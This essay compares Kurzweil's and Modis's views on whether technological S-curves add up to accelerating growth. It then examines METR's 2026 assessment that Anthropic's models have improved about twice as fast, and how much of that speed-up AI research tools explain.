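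Kurzweil accepts that every method levels off, but he argues that a new one takes over when the old one nears its limit, so the S-curves join up into continuing exponential growth. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In computing he counted five methods: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Across 49 machines spanning the twentieth century, speed per dollar kept rising through every change of method. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he adds that the pressure to find a new method grows as the limits of the old one become clear. For example, engineers turned to transistors when they couldn't shrink vacuum tubes any further without losing the vacuum.

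Whether S-curves add up to an exponential depends on how large each one is and how soon the next begins. If each method raises performance tenfold before leveling off, and a new one arrives every five years, performance grows tenfold every five years for as long as new methods keep coming. But if each method's gain is only the square root of the previous one's (10, then 3.2, then 1.8), the total gain never exceeds a factor of 100, however many methods follow. If each method instead brings a tenfold gain but lasts half as long as the one before, performance becomes infinite after ten years.

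In Kurzweil's history of computing, a new technology replaced the old one four times, but that doesn't show that the same will happen in AI, or that the replacement will be as good. He also overestimated how quickly computing would get cheaper. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card on sale that year, could do roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ at low precision, about a hundredth as many per dollar.

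### Modis's larger S-curve

Modis agrees that one S-curve follows another, but argues that the whole series is itself an S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until there were none left to find. In Modis's model, each wave lasts longer than the one before until the middle of the larger curve, and then the waves get shorter. If a worker notices that the product names on the boxes he loads change three times as often as they used to, he could conclude that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil takes the same shortening intervals between new methods as a sign of acceleration.

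Modis gets his tenfold limit from the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth starts to have a serious impact on society. He argues that no process can have such an impact before it reaches about 10% of its ceiling, and in three examples he places the knee at 7% to 13%. This would leave room for growth of about 7 to 14 times after the knee. But computers were already changing offices in 1993, when Intel's Pentium processor had 3.1 million transistors, and in 2012 Intel's Poulson had a thousand times as many.

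His forecasts have proved too low where growth has had time to continue. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about 30 times as many as Intel's 2012 Poulson chip. He also thought internet use in the United States had peaked at 72% of the population, but more than 90% now use it. In both cases he mistook a temporary or imagined slowdown for a sign that growth was nearing its limit.

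Modis's broadest argument uses 28 turning points from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all were equally important, and defined the change each one brought as its importance divided by the time until the next. An exponential fitted to these changes predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while an S-curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that the exponential's three dates had passed without a milestone, and suggested that AI might be part of the 2033 milestone.

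In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts AI as a milestone that has already happened, comparable in importance to the internet. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted, and expects the next milestone around 2050. The exponential's failed date predictions are evidence against the steepest kind of acceleration, but the peak Modis sees in our time is an extrapolation. The 28 years he puts between the internet and AI are the shortest gap in his list, after two gaps of 46 years, so all his data lie on the rising side of the curve. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, the gap would have been 17 years.

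Korotayev also expects change to slow after the date others call the singularity. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models the history of AI as a sum of S-curves, partly because a logistic curve fits the number of papers about language models better than an exponential does. The better fit is weak evidence of a ceiling, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling can always fit at least as well as an exponential, and the number of papers doesn't measure what AI can do.

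Modis himself raises the concern that any list of turning points, including his own, will look crowded near the present because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Somebody once told him, for example, that Facebook belonged on the list. The concern also applies to Kurzweil, who used the same data in *The Singularity Is Near*. If memory explains the crowding, the milestones are not evidence of an approaching singularity or peak.

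## Has AI already sped up AI research?

AI has very probably sped up research at Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since late 2025 as before. It is much less clear how much of the gain came from AI, and whether the pace is still rising.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR published the findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures.

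METR's central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

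The ratio falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Outsiders can see METR's conclusions and the index, but not its estimates of algorithmic progress or most of its reasons for crediting AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed their work.

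Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

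Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met roughly when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

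METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

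The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reasoning training, and then kept improving at that rate. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. If Anthropic got the same one-time benefit a year later, coding agents need not have caused its speed-up. This would also help explain why the ratio is lower when other developers are included.

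That account plausibly explains the start of the acceleration. Anthropic's release of a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025 fits it less well, although the company may have expanded this kind of training only later. METR says that AI explains most of the acceleration *now*, but most of the evidence needed to decide between the two accounts is redacted.

The shape of the rise is also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models in METR's chart don't fit this pattern. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well.

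Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did double the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each supplied half of the old pace. If compute's contribution stays the same, algorithms must supply 1.5 times the old total pace, up from 0.5, to double it, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the old pace, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

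Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experiments count equally and only labour increases, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times (3²) as much effective labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine. Because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, she thinks the present figure may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, if AI also helps researchers get more from each experiment, a smaller increase in labour would be enough. The staff reports are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

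*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted that analysis too. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the speed-up rules out the most pessimistic views about compute. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research output, so a 2.5-fold or threefold gain from labour alone would already exceed that limit. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later, and has always considered that more likely than an early slowdown.

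### Why eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

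Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up only that half. If code can moderately substitute for other work, with the elasticity of 1 that economists usually assume, eight times as much code raises a researcher's output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8.

The elasticity matters very little, because researchers also change how they spend their time. The table applies Kwa's model to three cases, all with exactly eight times as much code.

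| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

Researchers who code faster use the time they save for other work when code can't replace that work. If code can replace it, they code for most of the day, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code.

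The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. At the central estimate of 1.83, eight times as many lines is only 4.4 times as much working code, and the gain in output falls to 2.1-fold. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it might have very little value. With those figures, there is 2.7 times as much useful code, and the gain in output is 1.6-fold.

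Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that overall research speed rises with researcher speed to the power 0.55. By that rule, the 2.8-fold gain for researchers becomes 1.8-fold overall, and Rush's 1.6-fold becomes 1.3-fold. Kwa's own central estimate of 2.5-fold for researchers becomes about 1.7-fold.

All these figures leave out AI's help with work other than coding, so the true gain could be higher. They also assume that researchers divide their time sensibly. If researchers write more code because coding with AI is fun, the model overstates how useful the code is.

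### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, had already objected that the report's staff survey was too small, and that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed to give much evidence about risk.

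The main reason for doubt is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. AI made them 19% slower, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is weak evidence about the speed of work with today's far more capable agents, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR then had trouble repeating the trial. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of developers were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the newer estimate of the speedup was likely too low.

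People's estimates also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their work with AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Part of the difference comes from work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic had not thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, so they should not be valued at that much.

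### Can AI choose the right experiments?

AI coding help speeds up research less if people still have to decide what to try. Tests of research skill don't rely on self-reports, and they show rapid improvement. In one test, which Anthropic repeats with each model, Claude has to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

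A more open-ended project tested whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

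Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. These figures show that newer models make better suggestions than older ones, but not that Mythos has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, since the company picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

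Choosing the next step in a project is also easier than choosing which problems deserve a year of work, and Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at the second. But Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. If so, AI could speed up research a lot while people still choose its direction.

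### What forecasters expected

Many forecasters did not expect a speed-up of this size so soon. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted that progress would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. METR's 2025 pilot study of forecasts, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, noted that, if trends held, AI might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". A little over a year later, the best models' time horizon had reached about a working week.

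The record resembles Todd's wider scoring of AI forecasts, most of which were too low. The exception is AI 2027. Mowshowitz considers a doubling by late 2026 to be several months ahead of that scenario. But that comparison assumes METR's central figure. If the true figure were 1.3, the lowest value METR would find unsurprising, Greenblatt's forecast would have been right.

### One doubling or continuing acceleration?

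After one year, a company that has doubled its pace can look the same whether it will hold that new pace or keep doubling it. Holding the new pace would mean faster exponential progress, while repeated doubling would mean that progress is accelerating.

METR's chart shows AECI rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, so the old pace was about 15 points a year. The next table shows three simplified ways to gain 30 points in the first year. In the last row, the pace starts at 21 points a year and rises smoothly.

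| Points gained after | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 15 points, then the old pace | 22.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 45 |
| Pace doubles once | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Pace doubles every year | 12 | 30 | 55 | 90 |

On a scale like this one, a constant pace means exponential growth in efficiency, and a pace that doubles every year means doubly exponential growth. In the second year the three cases gain 15, 30 and 60 points, which are far enough apart to distinguish even with margins of error as wide as METR's. But Anthropic would have to keep including its unreleased models and add harder tests. METR notes that models are nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind the index, which could make a real acceleration look like a slowdown.

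Even in the middle row, AI's contribution has to keep growing. Suppose algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year, ideas get harder to find at the earlier rate of β = 0.4, and a one-time boost from AI doubles the pace of research. If nothing else changes, the pace falls to about 1.5 times its old level after one year and 1.3 times after two, because the extra progress uses up the easier ideas. A pace that stays doubled therefore suggests that each new model is helping more than the last, but not by enough to make progress accelerate.

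To find out why the pace changed, researchers would need to track each step of the feedback loop. Davidson divides it into how much research labour a better model provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much capability the effort produces. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. He adds that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up should conclude that capability was easier to gain than expected. That is right about the past year, but if the gains came from a new kind of training, further gains may get harder again once developers have used up its easier improvements.

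Data from other companies would help as well. Todd points out that a sudden gain can come from a feedback loop, but also from catching up with rivals or a one-off increase in compute. If AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should speed up again as their own agents improve. If reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's progress should now follow a straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

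*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested the shape of the curve directly by fitting several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of capability and comparing how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. The analysis dates from April, before most of the progress in METR's assessment.

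Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This would take a trajectory roughly as steep as the bottom row of the table, or steeper. One observed doubling of the pace is enough to take that possibility seriously, but it can't show whether the pace will double again or how long that would take.
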